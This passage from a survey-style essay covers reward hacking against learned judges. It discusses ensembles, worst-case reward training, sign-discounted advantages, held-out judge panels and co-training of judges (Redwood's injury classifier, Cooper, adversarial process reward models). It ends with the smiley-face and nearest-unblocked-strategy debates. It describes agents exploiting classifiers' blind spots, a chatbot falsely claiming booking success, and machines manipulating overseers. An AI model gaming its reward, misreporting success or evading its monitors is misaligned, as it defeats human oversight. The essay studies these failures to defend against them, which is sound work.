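Ono and colleagues recount the early results. Coste and others (2024) found that this method and a related one that penalizes disagreement between the models reduced reward hacking. In *Helping or Herding?* (2024), Eisenstein and others found that policies still exploited misleading features that all the models rewarded.

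Suppose each of three classifiers misses 10% of harmful acts, and an agent has 50 rewarded harms to choose from. If errors are independent from one act to the next, a single classifier has a 99.5% chance of missing at least one of the 50. If the three classifiers' misses are also independent of one another, the chance that at least one harm gets past all three is 5%. But if all three classifiers share half of their misses, that chance is still 92%, and adding more classifiers of the same kind barely changes it.

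Classifiers trained on the same labels are likely to make the same errors, as the two sizes of Delphi probably did in Ammanabrolu and colleagues' games.

Caution also produces more false alarms. If each of the three classifiers wrongly flags 10% of harmless acts and these errors are independent, the ensemble flags 27% of them. The agent then has to give up useful acts more often.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

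An ensemble guards only against errors on which its members differ. Liu and colleagues instead consider every possible true reward R that has a given correlation r with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour. Their method, Max-Min training, seeks the policy π that does best under the worst of these rewards:

max over π of min over R of E_π[R]

If both the proxy P and the true reward have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the minimum is

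r · E_π[P] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E_π[P]²)

ORPO, the earlier method from *Correlated Proxies*, also uses the χ² divergence to penalize unusual behaviour. Max-Min subtracts E_π[P]² from this divergence, so it penalizes only the part of a shift in behaviour that isn't proportional to the proxy.

The reference policy chooses uniformly among the 1,000 acts, and the classifier's approval has a correlation of 0.95 with acceptability. If the agent chooses uniformly among the 955 unflagged acts, the penalty is zero and the formula gives a gain of 0.21 standard deviations. If it always picks a missed harm instead, it earns the same approval, but the formula gives a loss of 4.36 standard deviations. These are also the true values, because acceptability here happens to be the worst reward consistent with the correlation.

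Liu and colleagues compared the methods in five environments, training each policy with five random seeds. All the proxies were faulty; the one in Pandemic, for instance, ignored political costs. In the language-model task, a 70-million-parameter model supplied the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model the true one. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO | Max-Min |
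|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomato watering | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

In traffic, tomato watering and the language-model task, Max-Min's gain was 25% to 35% smaller than ORPO's. In Pandemic, ORPO ended below the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Liu and colleagues' definition, while Max-Min ended above it. The comparison slightly favors ORPO, because the researchers tuned it using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have.

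Max-Min did much better on the estimated worst-case reward, with −268 against −19,600 in the traffic task, but it trains for exactly that measure. In the language-model task, the researchers also tested an ensemble of reward models, which achieved a higher proxy score than either method but a true reward of only 16.12.

The main weakness is that someone has to choose r. Liu and colleagues tried nine values in each of four environments, and only 13 of the 36 settings produced a better true reward than the reference policy. Only 0.3 and 0.4 did so in traffic, and only values of 0.7 and above did in Pandemic. No single value worked in all four environments, and a bad choice can leave the trained policy worse than the reference policy.

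Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from acts whose true reward is known. For a morality classifier, people could label a sample of the starting agent's acts. But the sample gives no information about acts the starting agent never performs, and the guarantee covers only policies that avoid those acts. To enforce this limit, the method uses a neural network to estimate how unusual each act is. In the Pandemic and blood glucose environments, the network flagged no acts as unfamiliar under any policy, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed them.

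### Discounting scores that could change sign

Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO, changes how much each score counts. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes the answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error in the sign trains the policy in the wrong direction.

Most reward models compute their final score as a weighted sum of internal features. Let hⱼ be the features of answer j and h̄ the group's average. The smallest change to the weights that can flip the sign of the advantage is then

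Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖

Training multiplies each answer's advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. Suppose two answers each have an advantage of 0.5, but their features lie at distances of 1 and 5 from the average. With ε = 0.2, their new advantages are 0.3 and −0.5. Training now makes the more unusual answer less likely, although the reward model scored it above average. The designer sets ε so that a chosen share of the advantages change sign. In one experiment, that share was 40%.

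Ono and colleagues tested this on summarization and on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for following instructions. The table shows how often a gold model rated the trained model's answer above a human-written reference answer. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the two smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones.

| Task and model | Before training | Ordinary training | Ensemble of three | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
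|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

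AdvPO, an earlier method, also allows for errors in the reward model but needs that model's training data. SignCert-PO was clearly ahead in the first and fifth rows. Elsewhere its lead over the next best method was small or absent. In the second row, BSPO, which changes how the reward model learns, reached 78.3%. The ensemble did worse than ordinary training on all the summaries and better on both instruction tests, though several of its results come from a single run.

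SignCert-PO added almost no computing time and caused little visible loss of quality. However, Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate, so the results depend on a measure of quality that developers usually lack. The method also needs a KL penalty, since quality collapsed with κ = 0.001 here too. It slows the reward model's decline but does not stop it. During ordinary training, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers dropped towards 50% (chance), and SignCert-PO kept it at only about 60%.

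The more serious limit for a morality classifier is that the method discounts only scores that a small change in the judge would reverse, so it doesn't discount errors the judge has firmly learned. If "kindly" produces a large advantage with only a small difference in features, Δ is large and training reinforces the word at nearly full weight.

### Checking with a held-out judge

A rising training score can't show whether any of these remedies worked. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 systems that judge robot behaviour, argues that the judge's accuracy before training can't show this either. Such a system's errors tend to average out when it only selects among existing recordings. But when a robot trains against the system, training searches for behaviour that the system scores wrongly, and one rare kind of such behaviour can be enough to make the score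 unusable. Every accuracy figure in the survey came from behaviour produced without this search.

Error margins have the same problem. Some judges come with a margin calculated from recordings with known outcomes, so that the true outcome falls within it a stated share of the time. The stated share holds only if later behaviour comes from the same source as the recordings, and training an agent against the judge changes the source.

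Wan and colleagues therefore propose scoring the agent at each checkpoint with a panel of held-out judges, which the agent never trained against. Developers would then report

gain under the held-out panel / gain under the training judge

A ratio of 1 means that the whole gain also appears in the panel's scores, and 0 means that none of it does. A negative ratio means that the panel's score fell while the training score rose. If we treat people as the panel in Peng and colleagues' story-writing experiment, the ratio is 0.47 for science fiction, and 0.91 and 0.92 for the other two story collections.

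The survey also recommends measuring the judge's error on behaviour from the first and last checkpoints, using the same labelling method for both. The text-game studies lack this comparison, and so does robotics, where Wan and colleagues found no shared benchmark for how easily training can exploit a learned judge.

Held-out judges don't change the agent, so they don't reduce its task performance, but they can share the training judge's blind spots. Human labels are a better check but more expensive. If reviewers read 300 random acts that the classifier accepted and find no harm, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted acts are harmful. They have to draw the sample from the final agent's acts. Even then, an agent that performs 100,000 accepted acts a day could still perform hundreds of harmful ones a day.

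A held-out judge loses some of its independence each time a developer uses it to make a choice. Trying 50 settings and keeping the one with the highest held-out score mildly optimizes against that judge. Ono and colleagues used the same gold models to choose settings and to report results, which may make the results look slightly better than they are. A developer can avoid this by setting aside some human labels and using them only after every choice is final.

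Besides keeping some judges out of training, developers can keep the agent's private reasoning hidden from the training judge. The agent then gains nothing directly by making that reasoning look acceptable, so a monitor can learn more from it later. The separation is incomplete, though, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer. Habits can spread from one to the other, as they did in Baldo and colleagues' story-writing run.

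## Training the judge alongside the agent

Co-training tries to correct the judge's errors as the agent finds them, whereas limiting the search or discounting doubtful scores leaves those errors in place. Developers train the agent for a while, collect the behaviour that scores best, have someone label it, retrain the judge on the labels, and go back to training the agent. The labels then cover the acts where the judge's errors currently matter, and a dataset collected in advance is unlikely to contain those acts.

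In the example of 1,000 acts, suppose the five missed harms earn slightly different rewards, all higher than the reward for any harmless act. The agent chooses the one with the highest reward, a reviewer labels it harmful, and the retrained classifier flags it. If the five have nothing in common, catching them all takes five rounds, and the agent chooses a harmless act in the sixth. If they are all of one kind, one round may be enough. The number of rounds therefore depends on how many separate kinds of missed harm earn more than harmless acts, and on how far the classifier generalizes from each label.

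### The loop as a game

Let y(a) be 1 if act a is harmful and 0 if not. In its purest form, co-training is a minimax problem:

min over f of max over π of { E_π[y(a) · 1[f(a) ≤ τ]] + w · E_ρ[(1 − y(a)) · 1[f(a) > τ]] }

The first term is the share of the agent's acts that are harmful but that the classifier fails to flag. The policy π maximizes this share, and the classifier f minimizes that maximum. The second term is the classifier's false alarm rate on a fixed collection ρ of ordinary acts, weighted by w. Without the second term, the classifier could reduce the first to zero by flagging every act.

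A real agent differs somewhat from this opponent because it chooses a harm the judge misses only if the harm raises its reward. That makes the judge's task easier, since errors that don't raise the agent's reward do no damage. But the loop doesn't expose those errors either, and exploiting them may raise the agent's reward when developers give it a different task.

This kind of training descends from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and others introduced in 2014. A generator produces pictures, and a discriminator estimates the probability D(x) that picture x is real:

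min over G of max over D of { E_real[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))] }

The discriminator's labels cost nothing, because the training program knows which pictures the generator made.

### Learning norms from demonstrations

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to behaviour. Its discriminator estimates the probability that act a in context c came from human demonstrations and not from the agent:

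D(c, a) = exp g(c, a) / (exp g(c, a) + π(a|c))

where g is a reward function that the discriminator learns. The agent's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to g(c, a) − log π(a|c).

Suppose demonstrators turn towards a trapped person 80% of the time and the agent does so 20% of the time. If both reach this situation equally often, a well-trained discriminator gives D = 0.8 for turning, and the agent's reward is log 4, or about 1.4. Once the agent also turns 80% of the time, D falls to 0.5 and the reward falls to zero. The function g settles at log 0.8, so developers can keep it as a reward function.

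Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used this method to teach an agent a norm that its task reward left out. The agent moves around a burning warehouse on a small grid and earns reward r for time spent on a goal tile. Lost workers escape only if the agent reaches them within 100 steps. In ten human demonstrations, people mostly went to the workers and ignored the goal tile. The agent then maximized

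λ · (g(c, a) − log π(a|c)) + (1 − λ) · r(c, a)

where λ now sets the weight of the norm against the task. With λ = 0.1, the agent both rescued workers and spent time on the goal tile. Unlike a filter that blocks single acts, g can reward a whole route towards a worker.

Peschl calls the results preliminary, and the method assumes that the demonstrators follow consistent norms. It also changes what the judge measures, because a discriminator trained on demonstrations scores how closely an act resembles the demonstrators' behavior. An acceptable act that none of them performed can therefore score as low as a harmful one.

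*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) added a way to correct the agent as it learns. The method first derived a reward function from each expert's demonstrations. During training, it then used answers about which of two recent trajectories was better, picking pairs whose answers would rule out as many weightings of the reward functions as possible. In a grid with six lost people, the agent consistently saved everyone after ten answers, and after 25 it balanced rescuing people with its other task as intended. A program supplied both the demonstrations and the answers. The answers change only the weights, so they can't remove a blind spot that all the reward functions share.

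### Redwood's injury classifier

The closest moral case is an older experiment in which people, rather than an agent, searched for the classifier's errors. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) ran it at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and reported it in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model continued fan fiction by one sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters was meant to reject any continuation that introduced a physical injury. The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, then ran three rounds of search for injuries that it missed.

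In the first round, contractors wrote snippets by hand while watching the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they thought it contained an injury and the classifier scored it below 0.05. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower the score. After each round, the researchers labelled the new snippets and trained a new classifier on everything collected so far.

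The table gives the average time contractors needed to find a new failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Original classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Retraining made failures roughly twice as hard to find, and the gain held for contractors working without the tool. The last classifier also resisted most of the snippets that had got past earlier ones. The snippets that did get past it worked nearly as well on its predecessors, so its remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that retraining had not fixed rather than new ones it had created.

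The final classifier was not visibly better than the original on ordinary text. Of 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 contained an injury, and each classifier missed two of those. The original rejected 25.5% of the harmless snippets and the final one rejected 24.5%. The false alarm rate stayed steady partly because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each classifier, the lowest that kept the quality of the stories roughly unchanged. Story quality could survive so many false alarms because the language model tried another sentence after each rejection, which wouldn't work for an agent with only one good way to do its task.

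The remaining failures tended to be less blatant. In the worst of ten failures sampled against the original classifier, a character who insists that he is fine learns that he has only one hand. In the worst of ten against the final classifier, a dead character sees her father in the afterlife, which only implies his death. But only one researcher rated the failures. When members of the team used the tool themselves, they also found ways to get direct injuries past the final classifier.

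Redwood Research later judged the project more harshly. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* says the team aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. But the team still saw failures in random samples, and the training didn't lower that failure rate or eliminate highly egregious failures. Redwood didn't take this as proof that the approach fails, since poor choices in the training process could explain the results. It also added a note to its first announcement, calling the announcement's tone "overly positive".

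### Judges with an answer key

Recent systems update the judge far more often, and they do so in mathematics, where a program can check many answers. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, trained a language model and its reward model together. The reward model reads the question, a reference answer and the model's solution. The language model writes 16 solutions to each problem and learns from their scores. The reward model then learns from a pair of solutions, one right and one wrong, by minimizing

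−log σ(R(right) − R(wrong))

where σ converts the difference in scores into a probability. The right solution is one of the 16 that a rule-based checker accepts. To get the wrong one, an assistant model rewrites the right solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the checker has to reject the result.

The checker works well for this because it is seldom wrong when it accepts a solution. In a test, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct (96%), although it accepted only 63% of all correct solutions. Its rejections are less reliable. Of the solutions it rejected, 28% were correct, so the pairs also depend on the assistant model actually introducing an error.

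The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Source of reward | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.5% | 54.6% |
| Fixed reward model | 24.8% | 29.2% |
| Rule-based checker alone | 42.2% | 57.5% |
| Cooper | 42.7% | 58.0% |

With the fixed reward model, the training reward rose to nearly 1 while accuracy collapsed. With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy rose. For Qwen with the fixed reward model, the paper reports an average of 38.9%, but the five scores average 29.2%.

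The reward model scored 89.4% on a standard accuracy test before training and stayed near 89.7% while it was being updated. So two reward models with almost the same test accuracy led to opposite results.

Cooper's success is less encouraging for moral judgment than it looks, because the checker alone, without a learned judge, gave almost the same accuracy. Cooper's wrong examples are also edited versions of correct solutions, whereas the usual loop uses high-scoring failures that the language model found. Retraining on fresh examples was enough to prevent the collapse here, but Hong and colleagues list the need for a domain-specific checker as a limitation.

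In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a separate model, the generator, to find errors that the judge misses. The generator rewrites a correct step in a mathematical solution, and the judge decides whether the new step is correct. The generator gets 1 point for an error that the judge accepts, 0 for an error that the judge catches, and −1 if the step is still correct. The judge gets 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Both start from an 8-billion-parameter model, and each trains for five updates while the other stays frozen.

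Juneja and colleagues used the finished judge to guide other models as they solved problems, sampling up to five candidates per step. They report a gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest competing judge. The printed averages don't match the individual scores, which give gains of 1.8 to 2.9 points over ReST-MCTS, a judge trained on tree-search data. The experiment shows better error detection, but it didn't train the solvers against the judge, so it doesn't show that the judge can resist exploitation by an agent in training.

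### Hardening the judge in advance

Developers can also do the adversarial training before the agent starts to learn, then keep the judge fixed. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, did this with reward models by altering answers in ways that shouldn't improve them. If the altered answer x′ scored higher than the original x, training added a penalty proportional to

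max(0, R(x′) − R(x))²

Their combined method used misspellings and shuffled words, word swaps chosen from the model's gradients, and inserted sentences. It also perturbed the numbers that represent words inside the model. The researchers tested the result by editing rejected answers for up to 512 steps to try to make them outscore the preferred answers. An inserted sentence counted as a successful attack if it raised the score at all. These are the success rates against a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

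| Attack | Ordinary reward model | Combined training, medium strength |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled or shuffled words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Word swaps guided by gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible word swaps | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The plausible swaps are the closest to what a language model would write, and they still nearly always succeeded, though they now took 83 edits on average, up from 49. Training the reward model to give paraphrases similar scores did little against any of these attacks.

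Tamber and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter language models against ordinary and hardened reward models, using two settings of the KL penalty. Another language model compared the resulting answers and preferred those from the models trained against hardened reward models, by margins of 4.0 and 6.9 percentage points at high strength and 3.7 and 6.2 at medium strength. The two strengths didn't differ significantly when compared directly.

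High-strength adversarial training kept the policy closer to its starting point than medium strength did, but its reward model fitted ordinary preference data worse than one trained without adversarial training. Medium strength therefore seems the better choice, since it gave answers of similar quality without worsening the fit. Tamber and colleagues infer from the smaller drift and the comparison model's preferences that reward hacking fell, but they didn't count exploits, and a policy can also drift less because it learns less.

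An earlier system, Adv-RM (Bukharin and others, 2025), comes closer to using an agent for the search. As Tamber and colleagues describe it, a policy learns to write poor, unusual answers that the reward model scores highly, and the reward model then trains on those answers. Adv-RM's evaluation did not include the standard attacks in the table.

### Where the correct labels come from

Every version of the loop needs a source of verdicts that the agent hasn't corrupted. Cooper has a checker and a reference answer. In Juneja and colleagues' system, a program compares each step with a reference solution and checks that the names, numbers and order of operations match. But there is no reference solution for judging whether it was acceptable to read a colleague's email.

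People can judge the cases used for retraining, but the loop sends them an unusual selection. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of harmful acts, and reviewers mistakenly approve 5%. If the two kinds of error are independent, reviewers approve only 5% of the acts the classifier misses, and retraining that fixes every miss they catch reduces its miss rate to 0.5%. Now suppose that soft wording causes most errors of both kinds, so the classifier misses four fifths of the acts that mislead reviewers. The classifier and reviewers then both miss 4% of all harmful acts, which is 40% of the classifier's misses. The same retraining reduces the miss rate only to 4%, but the same reviewers would measure it as zero, and further rounds would only confirm the remaining errors.

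How much the classifier's errors overlap with people's depends on the kind of harm. Redwood chose physical injury because people without special training can recognize it, and readers can easily recognize the injury to the character's only hand. People would also recognize the nonsense that Zhang and colleagues' language model learned to write. Euphemism is more worrying because it makes people's judgments milder too. Omissions are also more worrying, because a reviewer who reads only the agent's account can't tell that it left out a fact.

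People often disagreed even about what counted as injury. Contractors were supposed to submit only snippets they thought were injurious, but labellers classed just 46% of the handwritten training examples and 21% of the GPT-3 paraphrases that way. Some of this disagreement probably arose because people looking for something the classifier will accept drift towards borderline cases. Without the labellers' check, the classifier would have learned to flag many harmless sentences.

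Comparisons can reduce the dependence on reviewers. Tamber and colleagues' penalty doesn't require anyone to know how good an answer is, only that the alteration didn't improve it. For a morality classifier, reviewers could judge a plain account of an act, and the developer could apply their verdict to every other description of it. The classifier could then be trained on the agent's favourable descriptions, labelled with that verdict. But someone has to establish what the agent did before writing the plain account, and reviewers may still disagree about whether it was wrong.

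Developers could also write some norms down as rules. Cooper's checker was useful even though it missed more than a third of correct answers, so a moral rule wouldn't have to cover every case as long as it was reliable where it applied. One such rule could flag an agent for deleting files without permission. According to Neufeld et al. (2026), most attempts to impose norms on agents that use deep learning rely instead on implicit or observed norms. Rules wouldn't, however, give the judge new labels for the norms that are hardest to state.

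The judge itself is the cheapest source of labels and also the least reliable. Huang and colleagues retrain part of their reward model in every round by treating the answer it scored highest as better than the one it scored lowest. They also give it the language model's internal activity as input so that it can track changes in the policy. They report win rates 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points higher on a dialogue benchmark. But if the reward model overrates apologies and gives an apologetic answer the highest score, the update raises that answer's score further. Because the update adds no new information about human preferences, the judge's preferences can drift towards the agent's habits, and the two can match more and more closely.

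### Cycling, forgetting and false alarms

Even with perfect labels, training the judge alongside the agent may not converge. Suppose the agent has two ways to cheat, and the judge trains only on the latest failures. The judge learns to catch the first, so the agent switches to the second. By the time the judge catches the second, it has forgotten how to catch the first, and the agent can switch back. This can continue indefinitely, even though each round looks like progress.

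The mathematics of the game can cause cycling too. In a very simple version, the judge adjusts a number x to make the product xy small, while the agent adjusts y to make it large. They are in balance when both numbers are zero. If each takes a small step of size η in its own best direction, x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² per step, so they circle the balance point and slowly move away from it. Juneja and colleagues use an update that corrects for this by looking back at the previous direction:

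z_next = z − η(2F(z) − F(z_previous))

Here z holds both players' settings and F is the direction in which each player's loss rises. Juneja and colleagues add KL penalties and a bonus for varied behaviour, and argue that the game then converges. Because the game isn't zero-sum, this requires the penalties to be strong compared with the players' influence on each other. Juneja and colleagues don't claim to find the equilibrium in practice, since the theory concerns probabilities over outputs and not the weights of a neural network.

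A simpler remedy for forgetting is to keep old failures in the training data. Juneja and colleagues train their judge on equal parts correct steps and errors, and the errors come from both current and past generators. Redwood likewise trained its classifiers on the failures from every earlier round, which probably explains why the last classifier still caught most of them.

Remembering old failures doesn't help a judge against an agent that keeps finding new ones, as Baldo and colleagues' language model did. But in Li and colleagues' simulated shop, a monitor that kept learning trained a small agent to shop without cheating, where fixed monitors had largely failed. Much of the difference may come from the number of available exploits, since the shop had only two forbidden shortcuts and a story can go wrong in many ways.

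Retraining can also reverse the judge's response to a surface cue. If an agent learns to describe harmful acts with the word "kindly" and reviewers label only those acts, the judge may start treating "kindly" as a sign of wrongdoing and flag "I kindly returned her change". The retraining data therefore need harmless acts with the same wording. Developers also have to measure false alarms on ordinary behaviour after each round, because a stricter judge will always appear to have fewer blind spots.

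### What a higher search cost is worth

Doubling the search time, as in Redwood's experiment, matters less against an agent that searches automatically. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a profitable missed harm, and the agent makes 10,000 independent attempts during training. It finds ten on average. If retraining halves the chance per attempt, the agent finds five on average and has a 0.7% chance of finding none. Retraining would have to halve the chance per attempt eight times for the agent to have a 95% chance of finding none.

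Making the judge's errors harder to find is still useful when honest behaviour is easier to find. If honest work earns nearly as much reward as a harm the judge misses, and the agent finds the honest work much sooner, training may reinforce it before the agent discovers the harm. Co-training can then complement a KL penalty or early stopping, since each new failure takes more optimization to reach.

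Co-training can't establish that no failures remain, because any measurement of how hard they are to find applies only to the kind of search used. Redwood's researchers used the same tool as the contractors but different tactics, and found blatant failures that the contractors had missed. Tamber and colleagues found that hardening a text-retrieval model seemed to help much more against a search of up to 128 edits than against one of up to 512. An agent in training may search longer than these testers did, and in directions they didn't try.

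## Whether an agent should aim at a judge's approval

Most remedies so far keep a learned judge as the source of reward and try to limit the damage from its errors. Some researchers question whether anyone should build an agent that pursues a judge's approval. The dispute began long before most of these experiments, over a proposal to reward machines for making people happy.

### Hibbard's happiness recognizer

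Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, rejected controlling intelligent machines with laws like Isaac Asimov's, because laws are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine could look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines values instead. Researchers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had done and unhappiness discouraged it.

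A fixed recognizer that rewards a learning machine has the same structure as reward shaping with a fixed morality classifier. Hibbard warned that a crude version, a machine that maximized average happiness, might cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he advised against reducing a machine's values to a single number.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that a machine could satisfy such a recognizer with something worthless. Hibbard's email *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) quotes an exchange from that year in which Yudkowsky gave the example of quintillions of tiny mannequins. He added that the scheme would appear to work as long as the machine lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight. Later versions of the example replaced the mannequins with molecular smiley faces covering the galaxy.

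In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives two reasons for expecting this. One is that the machine may learn the wrong category. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and the number of rules for dividing them into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to that number. A vast number of these rules fit any realistic set of labelled pictures. If the training pictures show only smiles, frowns, cats and boats, a rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits them as well as a rule that doesn't.

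Yudkowsky argues that people reject the smiley face at once partly because they know what they want the machine to do, and this knowledge played no part in labelling the pictures. Similarly, he argues that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece can't settle whether switching off a patient's life support is murder, because nobody labelling the pictures would have had to consider the question.

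The counting argument is weaker than it seems, because it applies equally to classifiers that work. A vast number of rules fit the stories that RoBERTa-large was trained on, yet it classified most new stories correctly. Training evidently tends to produce rules fairly close to people's own, at least in familiar cases. The argument is stronger for cases that a search has picked out. For instance, Zhang and colleagues' search found nonsense that a highly ranked reward model scored above sensible answers.

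Yudkowsky's other reason applies even if the recognizer identifies human smiles perfectly. The machine can get smiles only by pleasing people while it is weak, but once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. More labels wouldn't help, because the recognizer already identifies smiles correctly. Similarly, an agent that could submit false descriptions could exploit even a morality classifier that judged every description correctly.

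### Hibbard's replies

Hibbard's email *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) answered a draft of Yudkowsky's criticism. He wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, recognizers would be more accurate than people and wouldn't be fooled by smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he added that the criticism contradicts itself because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one.

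There is no contradiction if separate parts of the machine do the planning and the recognizing. The planner can distinguish a smiley face from a person while the recognizer, unchanged since it was trained years earlier, scores the two alike. This ability doesn't correct the reward, and it may help the machine find more such cases. Hibbard's forecast of a better recognizer addresses this problem, but the recognizer would have to stay accurate on whatever the machine could produce, and accuracy on ordinary faces is weak evidence of that.

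Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky was criticizing an idea that Hibbard had already replaced. In his 2004 version, the recognizer keeps learning. One process learns to recognize people and their happiness, and is reinforced by the agreement of the people it currently recognizes. Another learns behaviour that makes those people happy. This is close to co-training, and it needs labels that the machine can't corrupt. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could mass-produce things that its recognizer classifies as people agreeing.

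In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a different mistake, which was that the machine would maximize its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He thought this admission made the smiley-face argument moot, but he still considered that argument wrong. His concession is nevertheless close to Yudkowsky's example of permanent smiles, because in both cases the machine changes people until an accurate recognizer approves.

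### Forbidding one act at a time

If a machine finds a bad way to score well, its designers can forbid it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from a reference site on AI alignment, argues that this often leads to a very similar act that the ban doesn't cover. Let Uᵢ be the machine's goal after i corrections and Pᵢ a penalty for the latest bad act. The corrected goal is

Uᵢ₊₁(x) = Uᵢ(x) − Pᵢ(x)

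The penalty lowers the value of only the acts it covers. If a forbidden act scored well because of its results, an act with nearly the same results will also score well.

In Arbital's example, a machine aims at human happiness, and each ban its designers impose works until the machine gains new options. At first it does odd jobs and tells jokes, but once it is capable enough, it considers giving people heroin. The designers penalize this, so it considers cocaine. They penalize all the prohibited drugs, so it plans to invent a new one. After they ban drugging people by force, it plans to pay people to do it, and later it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

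The argument depends on three conditions. The machine must be searching for acts that meet some criterion, so that blocking one act leads it to others that also meet it. The range of acts must be too large for the designers to list everything close to the forbidden one. Noughts and crosses fails this condition, because the designers can forbid the centre square and be sure that no other square is equivalent. The designers must also lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess programs have such a definition, because the rules specify what counts as a win, so nobody has to keep correcting the program's goal.

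The booking chatbot fits this pattern. When a filter stopped it from learning to falsely claim success, it learned to steer users away from booking. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* discusses whether a machine could infer further bans from examples of earlier ones, which is what a morality classifier is meant to do. The machine could then avoid imprisoning children even if nobody had mentioned that. The risk is that it learns to manipulate the people who supply the examples. A comment on the post describes an older case, in which Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko repeatedly found a strategy close to its previous one after the rules of a naval wargame changed.

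In a comment on Arbital's article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that anyone would build a system that maximizes one thing and rules out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because he thought the approach looked hopeless. He expected sensible designers not to maximize an explicitly defined goal. But reward shaping, which researchers have used in small games, follows the approach he describes, except that a learned classifier supplies the penalty. The classifier covers far more acts than a handwritten list. Whether that is enough depends on how many harmful acts that earn the agent reward it still misses.

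Arbital recommends letting a machine choose only from kinds of action that people have approved, rather than from everything not yet forbidden. A quantilizer does something similar by favouring actions that trusted people already perform. Both methods give up good actions that nobody has thought of.

### Making the judge withstand the search

Another response is to keep the judge's approval as the agent's aim and make the judge more robust. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) makes robustness to attack one of its main research goals, and on this view a judge has to withstand the agent that optimizes against it. According to the paper, researchers can't remove a learned system's errors with short patches, as they might in ordinary software, and training and testing on particular cases limits how well they can assess the system's coverage.

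Adam Gleave, founder of the research organization FAR AI, has argued that such judges may not be developed in time. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave and McLean (2023) distinguish a main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems that train or check it. They rate the risk that the main system will exploit its helper as high when the helper's score is the training signal, and as low to medium when the main system imitates demonstrations or when the helper only audits it. These ratings are subjective but follow from how strongly each method rewards the main system for exploiting the helper.

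The game of Go provides evidence that ability doesn't bring robustness. An opponent trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, a Go program, beat a superhuman version of it in 97% of games. Giving KataGo more time to search ahead helped, but a later version of the attack still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Go should be a favourable case for the defender, because Go programs are built to resist an opponent.

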